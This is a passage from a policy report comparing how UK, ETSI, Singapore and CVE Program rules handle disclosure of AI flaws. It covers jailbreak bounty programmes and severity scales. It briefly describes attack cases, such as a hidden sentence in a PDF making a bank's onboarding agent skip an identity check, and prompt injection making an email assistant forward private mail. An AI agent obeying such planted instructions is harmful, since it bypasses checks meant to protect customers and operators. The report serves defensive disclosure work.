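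The UK has written part of the device standard into law. Regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (PSTI Act) took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover default passwords, the reporting of security issues and how long a product will receive security updates. A manufacturer must publish at least one point of contact and say when a person who reports an issue will receive an acknowledgement and status updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

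The regulations also specify what the AI Code leaves vague. The information must be "accessible, clear and transparent", and manufacturers must provide it in English, free of charge, without waiting for a request and without asking for personal information. AI developers could adopt this as a definition of "clear and accessible", but nothing obliges them to, because the Act covers only connectable products. The manufacturer of a smart speaker must publish a contact for security reports, while a company that offers a similar voice assistant only through a website has no such duty under the Act.

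The device standard became more specific over time, and the AI standard may do the same. Both began as voluntary UK codes. The device code, published in 2018, asked companies for a public point of contact as part of a disclosure policy. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and then, in 2020, into a European Standard, which added the timelines. The AI provision started with less detail and has gained none through the same stages.

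### What the Software Security Code adds

The UK government tells readers to treat the AI Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software. Taken literally, this means developers have to follow both. That was difficult when the AI Code was published, because the software code was still a draft. The government published the final version more than three months later, on 7 May 2025, as the Software Security Code of Practice. The AI Code refers to it by two other names.

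The software code is also voluntary. It has 14 principles for organisations that develop or sell software, and it makes a senior leader responsible for them. Under Principle 3.2, vendors should "implement and publish an effective vulnerability disclosure process". The government had removed the word "effective" and the reference to a process from the AI draft, but both are in the software code, which the AI Code supplements. An AI company following both codes therefore has to do more than publish a clear policy, though this doesn't explain why the government removed the wording.

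Principle 3.3 extends the duty to finding, prioritising and managing vulnerabilities in software components. Under principle 3.4, vendors also report vulnerabilities to relevant parties where appropriate, and under 3.5 they provide timely updates and notifications to customers. Principle 3.4 partly makes up for the escalation provision dropped from the AI draft, although "where appropriate" leaves as much to the vendor's judgement as "when needed" did in the Joint Guidelines.

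| | AI Code 6.4 and EN 304 223 5.2.2-4 | Software Security Code 3.2 | EN 303 645 5.2-1 | PSTI regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to publish | Policy | Process | Policy | Information on reporting |
| Quality required | "Clear and accessible" | "Effective" | Publicly available | "Accessible, clear and transparent" |
| Contact details | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Timing of acknowledgement and updates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, at lengths the manufacturer chooses | Required, at lengths the manufacturer chooses |
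| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary standard | UK law |

The software code does not cover everyone who has to follow provision 6.4. In its list of typical cases, the UK government places software vendors under both codes, but it places organisations that only use third-party AI components, or that build an AI system for their own use, under the AI Code alone. A bank with an in-house fraud model would therefore have a duty to publish a policy but no duty to run an effective process.

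The ETSI standard omits the connection, leaving out both the sentence about the addendum and the list of typical cases. This is understandable, since a European Standard could hardly depend on a voluntary British code. However, the standard does not refer to ETSI's own standards for software or devices instead. The UK and ETSI provisions have identical wording, but a French or Japanese company using the ETSI text has only that sentence to follow, without the software code that a British software vendor also has.

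### From specification to European Standard

The provision could have changed at several points as it went through ETSI. The government originally planned to submit the Code in September 2024 but did not finish the text until January 2025. ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification on 23 April and counted 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that organisations could track, with the disclosure policy among the 72.

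ETSI's members alone approve a technical specification, whereas a European Standard goes to national standards bodies for comment and a vote. ETSI put the AI standard through this procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the wording of the disclosure provision did not change.

ETSI did change who has to follow the disclosure requirement. The UK Code defines System Operators as those responsible for embedding or deploying an AI system. ETSI added responsibility for a system's "ongoing maintenance" in the technical specification and kept it in the European Standard. A contractor that maintains a hospital's diagnostic system, but didn't build or install it, would need a disclosure policy under the ETSI text but perhaps not under the UK one. The addition is sensible because the contractor may be the first to receive a vulnerability report and the only one able to act on it.

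The method for testing conformance is less advanced. In the European Standard, ETSI says another document, TS 104 216, "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems" against the provisions. A month later, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a note from the UK technology industry's trade association, described TS 104 216 as still in development. ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, it is unclear what an assessor will look for in an AI disclosure policy. The tests for consumer devices are an obvious model, but TS 104 216 could not require timelines without going beyond the provision it is meant to test.

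Companies and officials are still working out how to put the provision into practice. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) describes a workshop where industry representatives and DSIT discussed practical steps. HackerOne, which sells disclosure and bug bounty services, says that the newest AI security standards emphasise continuous vulnerability disclosure. That overstates the emphasis in the ETSI standard, which gives disclosure one sentence. Although "implement" implies a continuing duty, the standard does not say how often an organisation should review its policy or test its reporting channel. Digital Watch, in *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, expects a further ETSI report, TR 104 159, on the risks of generative AI.

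The UK government has not yet updated its Code to match the European Standard. On the publication page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it says it will update both the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In January 2026 techUK expected this to happen soon, but in May 2026 the page still listed no update since 31 January 2025. The wording of provision 6.4 already matches. But if the government copies ETSI's text exactly, the AI Code will no longer refer readers to the Software Security Code, which contains the requirement for an effective disclosure process.

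## What does Singapore ask of the owners of AI systems?

Singapore asks for less than the UK does. In two sentences, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) advise organisations that run AI systems to give users a way to report concerns. The Guidelines do not ask them to publish a disclosure policy, promise a reply or announce the flaws they fix. The agency also runs SingCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which passes vulnerability reports to the organisations responsible. SingCERT has its own disclosure policy, but the Guidelines do not mention it.

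### Who counts as a system owner

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote the Guidelines for system owners that are adopting AI or thinking about it. The glossary doesn't define "system owner". One item lists system owners with developers and senior leaders as personnel who need training, so there the owner is somebody inside the organisation. In other items the owner checks suppliers and draws up incident plans, which sounds more like the organisation itself.

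The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *SingCERT Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defines a System Owner as the person or organisation responsible for a product or service. By that definition, a company selling access to a language model owns that service, and a shop that builds a chatbot on the model owns the chatbot. Both would need a way to receive vulnerability reports.

Much of the advice from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore suits businesses that build on a model better than the company that sells it. For example, the agency suggests that owners log prompts themselves, because outside providers may choose not to for privacy reasons. It gives the company selling the model no separate advice on taking vulnerability reports from the businesses that build on it.

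None of this is mandatory, since the agency says the Guidelines contain no prescriptive controls or requirements. Owners begin with a risk assessment, rank the risks by severity, impact and available resources, choose their measures, and decide whether to accept the risks that remain. An owner could do all of that and still decide against a reporting channel. That might be reasonable for a tool that summarises meeting notes for 20 employees, since they can tell the IT department. It would be much harder to defend for a bank's public chatbot, but the agency sets no minimum for either.

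### The item on disclosure

Item 4.4 of the Guidelines is headed "Establish a vulnerability disclosure process". In it, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore explains that AI's adaptive nature can make attacks and unintended behaviour hard to detect, even with monitoring. The agency asks for "a feedback process for users to share any findings of concern", which might uncover vulnerabilities. The item is 43 words long, about half the length of the paragraph in the Joint Guidelines.

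Monitoring software usually looks for unusual activity, so it may miss a chatbot that gives one customer part of another's loan application in a fluent, polite answer. But the customer will probably notice at once.

But this only justifies collecting reports. Despite its heading, the item doesn't cover disclosing flaws to anyone else, whether by telling customers or publishing an advisory. It also doesn't cover acknowledging reports or fixing flaws. An owner could satisfy it with a "report a problem" link and never tell the public about any of the reports.

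The agency was already one of the partner bodies behind the Joint Guidelines, which ask providers to let researchers test their systems and to publish bulletins when needed. Item 4.4 includes neither request. This may be because the two documents have different readers, since an organisation that rents a model often cannot permit tests of it or write an advisory about its internal faults. But Singapore's Guidelines also cover owners that train and host their own models, and this explanation does not apply to them.

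The word "users" also narrows the item. Almost anyone, including a security researcher, can become a user of a public chatbot, but the users of a bank's fraud-detection model are the bank's own analysts. A shopkeeper who notices that the model always misses a certain pattern of small payments isn't a user, though the bank would want to know about the pattern. A cautious owner would therefore let anyone report through the channel.

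"Findings of concern", on the other hand, is usefully broad. Customers can write in without knowing whether they have found a vulnerability, a temporary fault or an ordinary mistake. But many messages will be about what the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore calls hallucinations, incorrect answers that a system presents as fact. The agency limits its scope to cybersecurity risks to AI systems and leaves out AI safety, fairness and the use of AI for scams or disinformation. Staff therefore have to pick out the security problems, and the item includes no method for doing so.

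An annex to the Guidelines reproduces the MITRE ATLAS matrix of attack techniques, which includes data poisoning, leaks from language models and jailbreaks. Staff could compare a user's description with the matrix, though they will need to ask a follow-up question first if the complaint is something like "it told me something strange".

### Acting on a report

Other parts of the Guidelines give an owner more help with investigating a report. Suppose the bank's customer reports the leaked loan application. If the bank has logged prompts, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises, it can find the conversation and check whether other customers have received similar answers. If it has also tracked versions of its models, data and prompts, it can find out what changed before the leak began.

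The report also describes an incident, because the chatbot has already exposed somebody's data. The agency asks owners to have plans for incident response, escalation and remediation. Its examples of incidents range from malfunctioning chatbots to disruption of critical infrastructure, so many messages sent through the feedback process will describe incidents.

The bank then has to fix the problem without causing another, and the agency asks owners to manage the risks of updating a model. It also asks them to monitor their supply chain throughout the system's life, so the bank should at least know whose model it is using and whom to contact.

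The agency does not connect any of these measures to item 4.4, so it leaves owners to put together the logs, version records, supplier contacts and user reports. A large bank will have people who do this routinely, but a small firm that has just bought its first chatbot may not realise that the customer's message and the server logs belong in the same investigation.

Another weakness is that Singapore's agency leaves disclosure until the system is running, as the Joint Guidelines do. The UK government divides the life of an AI system into almost the same five phases but introduces disclosure earlier. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* places incident management and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in the earlier deployment stage, so an owner could have both in place before it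 has a reporting channel. The agency does expect owners to go back through the earlier stages many times, so a second release would fare better than the first.

### The Companion Guide

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore refers owners to the Companion Guide, which it developed with AI and security practitioners, for practical measures. The guide collects controls and good practice from industry and academia. It also refers readers to MITRE ATLAS and to two lists of major risks, one for machine learning and one for generative AI, from the software security non-profit OWASP.

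These resources help owners understand a vulnerability report more than respond to it. OWASP's lists could help an engineer recognise that a user has described a prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model overrides its instructions, but they don't cover how to reply to the user, agree a publication date or write an advisory. Owners need something like the NCSC's disclosure toolkit for that.

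Like the Guidelines, the Companion Guide is optional: the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore calls it "not mandatory, prescriptive, or exhaustive". The agency plans to keep updating it and invites suggestions by email. It could therefore add fuller advice on disclosure without rewriting the principles or waiting for a standards body to vote, a step the UK's text required at ETSI.

### The addendum on AI agents

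The agency's main addition since then has been an addendum on securing AI agents. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced it at Singapore International Cyber Week in October 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 22 October to 31 December. The agency released the addendum on 17 June 2026. The opening line of the page for that release still includes "for public consultation", although the consultation had closed almost six months earlier.

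According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the addendum has two main parts. One helps owners identify risks from what an agent can do, for instance by mapping its workflow to find where an attacker could get in. The other gives controls for each stage of development. The examples have different levels of autonomy and include coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. The agency's summary does not mention outside reports of flaws. Owners are supposed to read the addendum together with the 2024 texts, so item 4.4 also applies to agents.

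A workflow map could be very useful when someone reports a vulnerability. A bank might, for example, use an agent that reads an applicant's documents, checks the details against a database and opens an account. If an applicant discovered that a sentence hidden in a PDF made the agent skip the identity check, the fault could be in the tool that reads PDFs, the language model, or the bank's decision to let the agent open accounts without another check. A map would show the bank's staff which component handled the document and which supplier to call. Otherwise they may spend days working that out while the trick still works.

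Item 4.4 fits agents less well in one respect, because agents act on other people's systems. If a coding assistant starts sending suspicious requests to a code-hosting service, the service's security staff may be the first to notice. They aren't users of the assistant, so a feedback button inside it doesn't help them. They need a public contact address, but providing one isn't part of item 4.4.

### How SingCERT handles reports

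Singapore's national policy on vulnerability disclosure is more detailed than the disclosure item in its AI guidelines. It gives roles to the "Informer" (who has found a suspected vulnerability), the System Owner and SingCERT. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* calls the process responsible vulnerability disclosure and defines it as informing the owner so they can reduce or remove the risk. The definition does not include publication, which is central to what most of the industry calls coordinated disclosure.

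The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore encourages anyone who knows of a suspected vulnerability to first report it directly to the System Owner. This is usually the quickest route, but the owner needs a reporting channel that outsiders can find.

The agency therefore advises owners as well. HackerOne's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, an entry in the company's map of disclosure rules, records that System Owners "are encouraged to develop their own vulnerability disclosure policies". This matters more for an AI company than anything in item 4.4. The agency asks AI owners only for a feedback process, but it asks owners of products and services in general for a disclosure policy, which is much closer to the UK's requirement.

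The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says that when an informer sends a report to SingCERT, the national response team, SingCERT will help to contact the owner and pass the report on. If a chatbot company hasn't replied to a researcher, a message from SingCERT is more likely to reach someone senior. Informers can't always rely on this help because, according to HackerOne, the policy also sets out when SingCERT cannot act as a go-between.

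The agency is also a CVE Numbering Authority, so it can assign CVE identifiers. That could help when a small company's AI product has a flaw, because the company is unlikely to be able to assign an identifier itself.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says in its answers to common questions that SingCERT will keep information specific to an organisation's site confidential unless the organisation authorises its release.

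The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore states that the policy is neither a bug bounty nor permission for researchers to actively test the systems of organisations in Singapore. The policy also does not authorise anything that might break the law, including the Computer Misuse Act 1993, the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 and foreign laws. Reporting a flaw to SingCERT therefore does not excuse an informer who broke the law to find it.

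SingCERT reasonably does not give permission to test other people's systems. That permission has to come from the owner, so the missing consent clause in item 4.4 matters. A researcher who sends a chatbot several hundred crafted prompts to see whether it will reveal personal data has more to explain than a customer who stumbles on a leak while asking about a loan, and may end up holding other people's data. An owner that wants researchers to run such tests should state in its policy which ones it allows.

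### Two texts from one agency

HackerOne dates SingCERT's policy to October 2024, the same month the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its AI Guidelines. The policy covers products and services in general, so it can apply to AI systems without mentioning them. Item 4.4 of the AI Guidelines could easily have linked to the policy but doesn't. The section on risk assessment does link to two of the agency's own guides, one on threat modelling and one on assessing risks to critical infrastructure.

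The agency tells owners to use the Guidelines alongside existing IT security practices, and a diligent owner could find the policy that way. But the owners who most need advice on disclosure are the least likely to look for a second document. The agency could have added a sentence to item 4.4 to tell them that it recommends a policy and that SingCERT may contact them with a report.

### How a UK Developer's task differs

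| | System owner under Singapore's item 4.4 | Developer under the UK Code |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | "Should", in non-mandatory guidance | "Shall", in a voluntary code |
| What to set up | A feedback process | A published vulnerability disclosure policy |
| Who can report | Users | Not limited |
| What they can report | "Any findings of concern" | Vulnerabilities |
| Stage | Operations and maintenance | Development |
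| Time to reply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the Code; its guide recommends timelines |

A system owner in Singapore can keep its whole vulnerability disclosure arrangement inside its product, while a Developer that follows the UK Code has to publish something that a customer or an assessor can look for. Sotiropoulos's UK guide lists both the Guidelines and the Companion Guide as references, but its advice on policies and timelines goes well beyond item 4.4.

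A company that works in both countries could start with the UK requirement, which covers most of what Singapore asks for. It would still need to check how it invites reports. If its page mentions only "vulnerabilities", a customer who has seen a chatbot do something odd and doesn't know why may be put off reporting it. The Singapore agency hopes to receive that kind of report. The company could publish its policy for researchers and put a plainer invitation inside the product, as long as the people who read those messages know which ones to send to the security team.

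## Which flaws in an AI system should a disclosure policy cover?

Before staff can sort such messages, the company has to decide which problems its disclosure policy covers. The national guidelines all cover bugs in the software around a model, attacks through its inputs or training data, and leaks of data or model details. They are unclear about jailbreaks, also called safeguard bypasses.

### Four kinds of flaw

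Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. The affected products include LiteLLM, a gateway that applications use to send requests to different companies' models. The security company Expel lists CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that could leak data, and tells users to update to version 2.0.65. Companies can handle reports of such bugs much as Apache handled the flaw in its Log4j library.

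Other attacks work through a model's inputs or training data. A prompt injection might make an email assistant follow instructions in a stranger's message and forward private correspondence. Data poisoning might cause a fraud-detection model to miss fraudulent payments to one account.

A model can also leak information. Sotiropoulos distinguishes model inversion, where an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs, from model extraction, where an attacker queries a model to recreate it. A chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions is a borderline case. Anthropic doesn't consider this a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own chatbot's instructions, but a company that had put a password in its chatbot's instructions would want the leak reported.

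A safeguard bypass may not leak data or damage the system. If a user gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, the service keeps running and customers' data stays private. Many specialists class bypasses as a safety problem rather than a security one because the danger is to people outside the system.

### What the guidelines include

NCSC and CISA define adversarial machine learning as exploiting "fundamental vulnerabilities" in machine learning components, including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. They say this can worsen a model's classification, let users perform unauthorised actions and allow attackers to extract sensitive model information. They name prompt injection and data poisoning as methods.

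It is less clear whether the agencies count a jailbreak, which bypasses a model's guardrails, as a vulnerability. They ask providers to put effective guardrails around a model's outputs "if necessary" and to prevent malicious use of their systems, but they say that tests for safety or fairness are outside the scope of the guidelines. A provider could treat a jailbreak as an unauthorised action by a user, and so as a vulnerability, or as a safety failure that the guidelines don't cover.

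The UK government and ETSI both mention data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Neither defines "vulnerability", so the best evidence of what they meant is the guide to the Code. Sotiropoulos lists the threats it should help with, including backdoors, supply-chain attacks, model theft, the disclosure of personal data and prompt injection.

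Singapore's agency draws the clearest boundary, because it leaves AI safety out of its Guidelines. The consultation draft also excluded misuse in cyberattacks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), a law firm's summary. A case in which a user tricked a chatbot into writing malware would seem to fall outside the scope on both grounds. However, the annex lists jailbreaks, and an owner that followed the item on disclosure by inviting "any findings of concern" would receive reports of bypasses even if it had not planned to.

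| Kind of flaw | Joint Guidelines | UK Code and ETSI standard | Singapore Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs around the model | Included | Included | Included |
| Attacks through inputs or data | Included | Included | Included |
| Leaks of training data or model details | Included | Included, judging by the guide | Included |
| Safeguard bypasses | Unclear: safety tests excluded, but "unauthorised actions" included | Unclear: the guide excludes misuse but covers jailbreaks in its incident plans | Unclear: AI safety excluded, but jailbreaks appear in the annex |

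### Misuse in the UK guide

In the UK guide, Sotiropoulos puts the misuse of AI models out of scope but adds that there is "some crossover" because AI security underpins AI safety. He names measures in the guide that could also reduce misuse, such as human oversight, access controls and limits on request rates, but does not include a disclosure policy among them.

Yet the guide's sample incident plans cover jailbreaking, and its definition of prompt injection would include many jailbreaks. Sotiropoulos defines prompt injection as exploiting "a vulnerability in AI models" with prompts that produce "unintended or harmful outputs". Someone who reports a jailbreak that fits this definition is reporting a vulnerability, and the Code requires a policy for vulnerabilities.

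A company that relied on the misuse exclusion would have a plan for when a jailbreak spread on social media, but no way for a researcher to report the same jailbreak privately beforehand. It makes more sense to read the exclusion as covering what people do with a model, such as producing misinformation, and to treat a way around the model's protections as a reportable flaw. The UK government could clarify this in one sentence when it updates the guide.

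### The 2025 advice on safeguard bypasses

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's centre for testing advanced AI models, has since given advice specifically on bypasses in *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 blog post written with the NCSC. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* names the post's authors as Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at the institute.

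They considered how far ordinary cybersecurity tools could help, starting with the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also drew on the institute's experience of evaluating safeguards and of helping to judge a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in attacking AI agents. Their advice covers Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, through which outsiders report bypasses, and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which also offer rewards.

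The two bodies broadly welcomed such programmes, including new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they thought outside reports could help developers keep safeguards effective after a model's release, and that the programmes could encourage responsible disclosure, involve more of the security community and give researchers practice.

They suggested three principles:

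- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Carry out an internal review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launching the programme.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

The advice on reproducing reports is particularly useful for AI. If an ID leads to a stored conversation, staff can see what the model answered, even if it refuses when they try the same prompt again. A developer that doesn't review the model first may pay outsiders to report flaws its own testers could have found quickly.

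According to Rowe, the NCSC and the institute also say that developers must first have robust and mature approaches to security management and responsible disclosure, because otherwise they might not handle reported bypasses properly. A small company following the UK Code should therefore get its ordinary disclosure policy working before it invites the public to attack its safeguards, but it shouldn't ignore a bypass that somebody reports before then.

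They warned that sorting and managing the reports could involve significant overheads, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer or more secure. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, argued that disclosure alone is not enough and that keeping defences up to date is the harder task.

The warning about overheads looks even more apt now. Participants at a July 2026 forum run by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI-assisted reports of software flaws had sharply increased their workloads, and that many of the reports were duplicates, false positives or hallucinations. Automation had helped only to a limited extent. A bypass programme would be at least as exposed to this problem, since anyone with an account can generate thousands of prompts.

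The post is less definite about public disclosure than the magazine's headline suggests. The NCSC and the institute supported inviting the public to report bypasses but left open how public and open the programmes should be. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they wanted researchers to study this question, along with what incentives to offer, how to mitigate the weaknesses, what to borrow from other areas of cybersecurity, and how to collaborate on attacks that work against several models. They also asked how to judge severity when the deployment context is unknown.

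Caution about publishing flaws in AI systems is sensible. An advisory for a software bug helps users because they can install the fix, while an advisory that explained a working jailbreak might help only attackers if the developer had no remedy. But secrecy also prevents customers from knowing how often the safeguards fail. A developer could publish the type of harm, the models affected and the time taken to respond, without the prompts or the outputs.

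### Why CVE identifiers fit model flaws badly

The 2023 guidelines seem to encourage providers to include CVE identifiers in their bulletins. This is easy for the bug in Claude Code, since users can check whether they have the fixed version. A flaw in a model is harder to describe in a CVE record.

A hosted model may have no fixed version, which complicates disclosure. The company can change the model, its instructions or its filters several times in a month, and its customers may not know which combination they are using. Results also vary between runs. A prompt that triggers a flaw in three of 100 attempts may never trigger it in a short test, so a finder has to report how often the prompt worked and under what settings. A fix may also be partial, because training a model to refuse one wording may leave others that still work.

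The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, leave room for such flaws. They recommend but don't require that a record list fixed versions, and they allow it to identify the affected product by date. A special tag marks flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. Organisations that assign identifiers should do so whether or not a fix exists, and may give a new identifier to a weakness that remains after an incomplete fix. They must not refuse to assign an identifier solely because the technology is AI.

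The bigger obstacle is deciding whether the problem is a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow the violation of a security policy. A prompt injection that exposes private files clearly meets the definition. A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions breaks the developer's usage policy, but it is debatable whether that is a security policy.

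Under another CVE Program rule, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability. This weighs against including most jailbreaks, because many safeguards are classifiers that detect dangerous requests but sometimes miss them. The rule makes exceptions for detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in their implementation. A software error that stopped a classifier from running could therefore qualify, but a single harmful request that it misjudged probably would not. In unclear cases, the rules favour assigning an identifier so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue by the same name.

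NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models out of the catalogue. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, compares a model to a database. If an application passes an attacker's query to its database unchecked, the flaw is in the application, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is behaving as its training led it to, and the application around it should control access and catch bad inputs. NVIDIA also argues that an identifier for a weakness common to all models would give nobody anything to fix. It allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model, because the altered weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are a specific file that users can find and remove.

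The argument works well for general weaknesses, but less well where one model is much easier to attack than its competitors, because a company choosing between them would benefit from a public record of the difference. It also assumes that application makers can protect themselves. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality each get their own identifier if there was a secure way to use it, and share one if there wasn't. Applied to AI, these rules would give separate identifiers to chatbots whose makers left out an effective safeguard, but a single identifier to a model flaw that no application maker could avoid.

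Other companies want to expand the catalogue. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for adding new standards for AI vulnerabilities to established frameworks such as the CVE Program. In *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, Keller says that the lack of a common language for AI flaws leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs. Both companies sell security products and would gain from a larger catalogue, but inconsistent naming is a real practical problem. If three researchers each give the same weakness a different name, a customer may think there are three weaknesses.

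### Scoring severity

The usual severity scores also fit safeguard bypasses poorly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System mainly measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon might score close to zero on all three. Severity also depends on where the system is deployed, since a bypass that is a nuisance in a shop's chatbot is a serious danger in an agent that can make payments.

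In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for one type of bypass, those that unlock help with cyberattacks. It developed the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each step several times more serious than the last, and assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
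- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The score depends on the date of the assessment. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that let a model discover the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4j. Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one, for instance when no remedy is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

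This scale measures a bypass better than an ordinary severity score does, though it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons and is of little use for rating a bypass that makes a company's chatbot insult customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers who do the scoring have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They want published criteria and, ideally, an independent expert to hear appeals. Both work in AI safety, Barton-Cooper at the training programme MATS and Gleave as head of the testing organisation FAR.AI.

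### What the CVE Program and CISA had done by late 2026

In January 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group was still trying to clarify when AI flaws should get identifiers, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October record that the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

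It is difficult to tell how many AI flaws the CVE catalogue already contains. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) designed a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply-chain flaws and adversarial attacks on AI.

In 2026 the CVE Program turned its attention to the flaws that AI finds in other software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum, where the program asked how to cope with the volume of reports. Daniel Larson of CISA said pressure was growing on the bodies that assign identifiers when no other organisation is responsible. In April, Infosecurity Magazine had reported that the daily average of new CVE records rose from 132 to 174 in a year.

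The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also focuses on vulnerabilities that AI companies find with their models in other suppliers' products. For an initial six months, leading AI companies can assign identifiers to these vulnerabilities if people validate the findings and the companies notify suppliers before disclosing the vulnerabilities publicly. The pilot does not cover reports of flaws in the AI companies' own models.

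CISA lists exploited bugs in AI infrastructure in the same catalogue as bugs in SonicWall's network equipment, which suits flaws of that kind. In September it published a white paper on the quality of CVE data. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the white paper did not address software identifiers, the standard names that link a record to a product. Better identifiers would help with AI models too, because a record is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it refers to the model they use.

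### One reporting route or two

A company can take all reports through one channel or keep a separate one for safety problems. One argument for a single channel is that finders often can't tell which kind of flaw they have found. An applicant who discovers that a hidden sentence makes a bank's AI agent skip an identity check may have found a software bug, a prompt injection, a weak safeguard or all three. With two channels, each team may assume the report belongs to the other.

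Lai and Spring's argument that AI is a type of software also supports using the existing process. The open-source tool FLARE-AI is another point in favour because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's coordination process. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other US universities released the tool in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse dedicated to jailbreaks, with one set of severity criteria and a limited period of secrecy while developers work on a fix.

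The best reason for a separate channel is that safety reports take different work to assess. A security engineer can reproduce a login bug but may have no idea whether a model's chemistry instructions would work, and a company may not want many employees to read them. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers and asks people to report safety issues through dedicated channels. Google also handles jailbreaks separately and relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google believes fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they dispute the need for long-term work, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

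Barton-Cooper and Gleave had poor experiences with separate channels. When they tried the feedback button in Google's product, they received no acknowledgement and could not describe the method behind a bad answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a serious jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and got only an automated reply. These are a few attempts by two critics, but they show that a separate channel can lack basic features of a disclosure process, such as an acknowledgement from a person.

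The best arrangement is probably one public address with separate teams behind it. The security team would acknowledge every report and pass bypasses to safety specialists, who would have their own severity scale and stricter rules on who could read them. This would follow the NCSC and the AI Security Institute in building bypass reporting on a working disclosure process. A company that preferred two addresses could publish both in the same policy, explain in plain language which problems go where, and promise a reply from each.

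## Who must act when the flaw lies in a supplier's model?

A company with one public address for vulnerability reports will sometimes receive a report about a flaw in a supplier's model. The UK government and ETSI require the model's developer to send warnings and fixes to the businesses that use the model, and those businesses to pass them on to their own users. But no provision explicitly requires a business to pass a report up to the developer, which may be the only company able to fix the model.

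### Warnings and fixes

The chain consists of four requirements, with the same wording in both texts. End-users are the consumers and employees who use the system.

| Requirement | UK Code | ETSI standard | Deadline | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell End-users | 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | None | Not specified |
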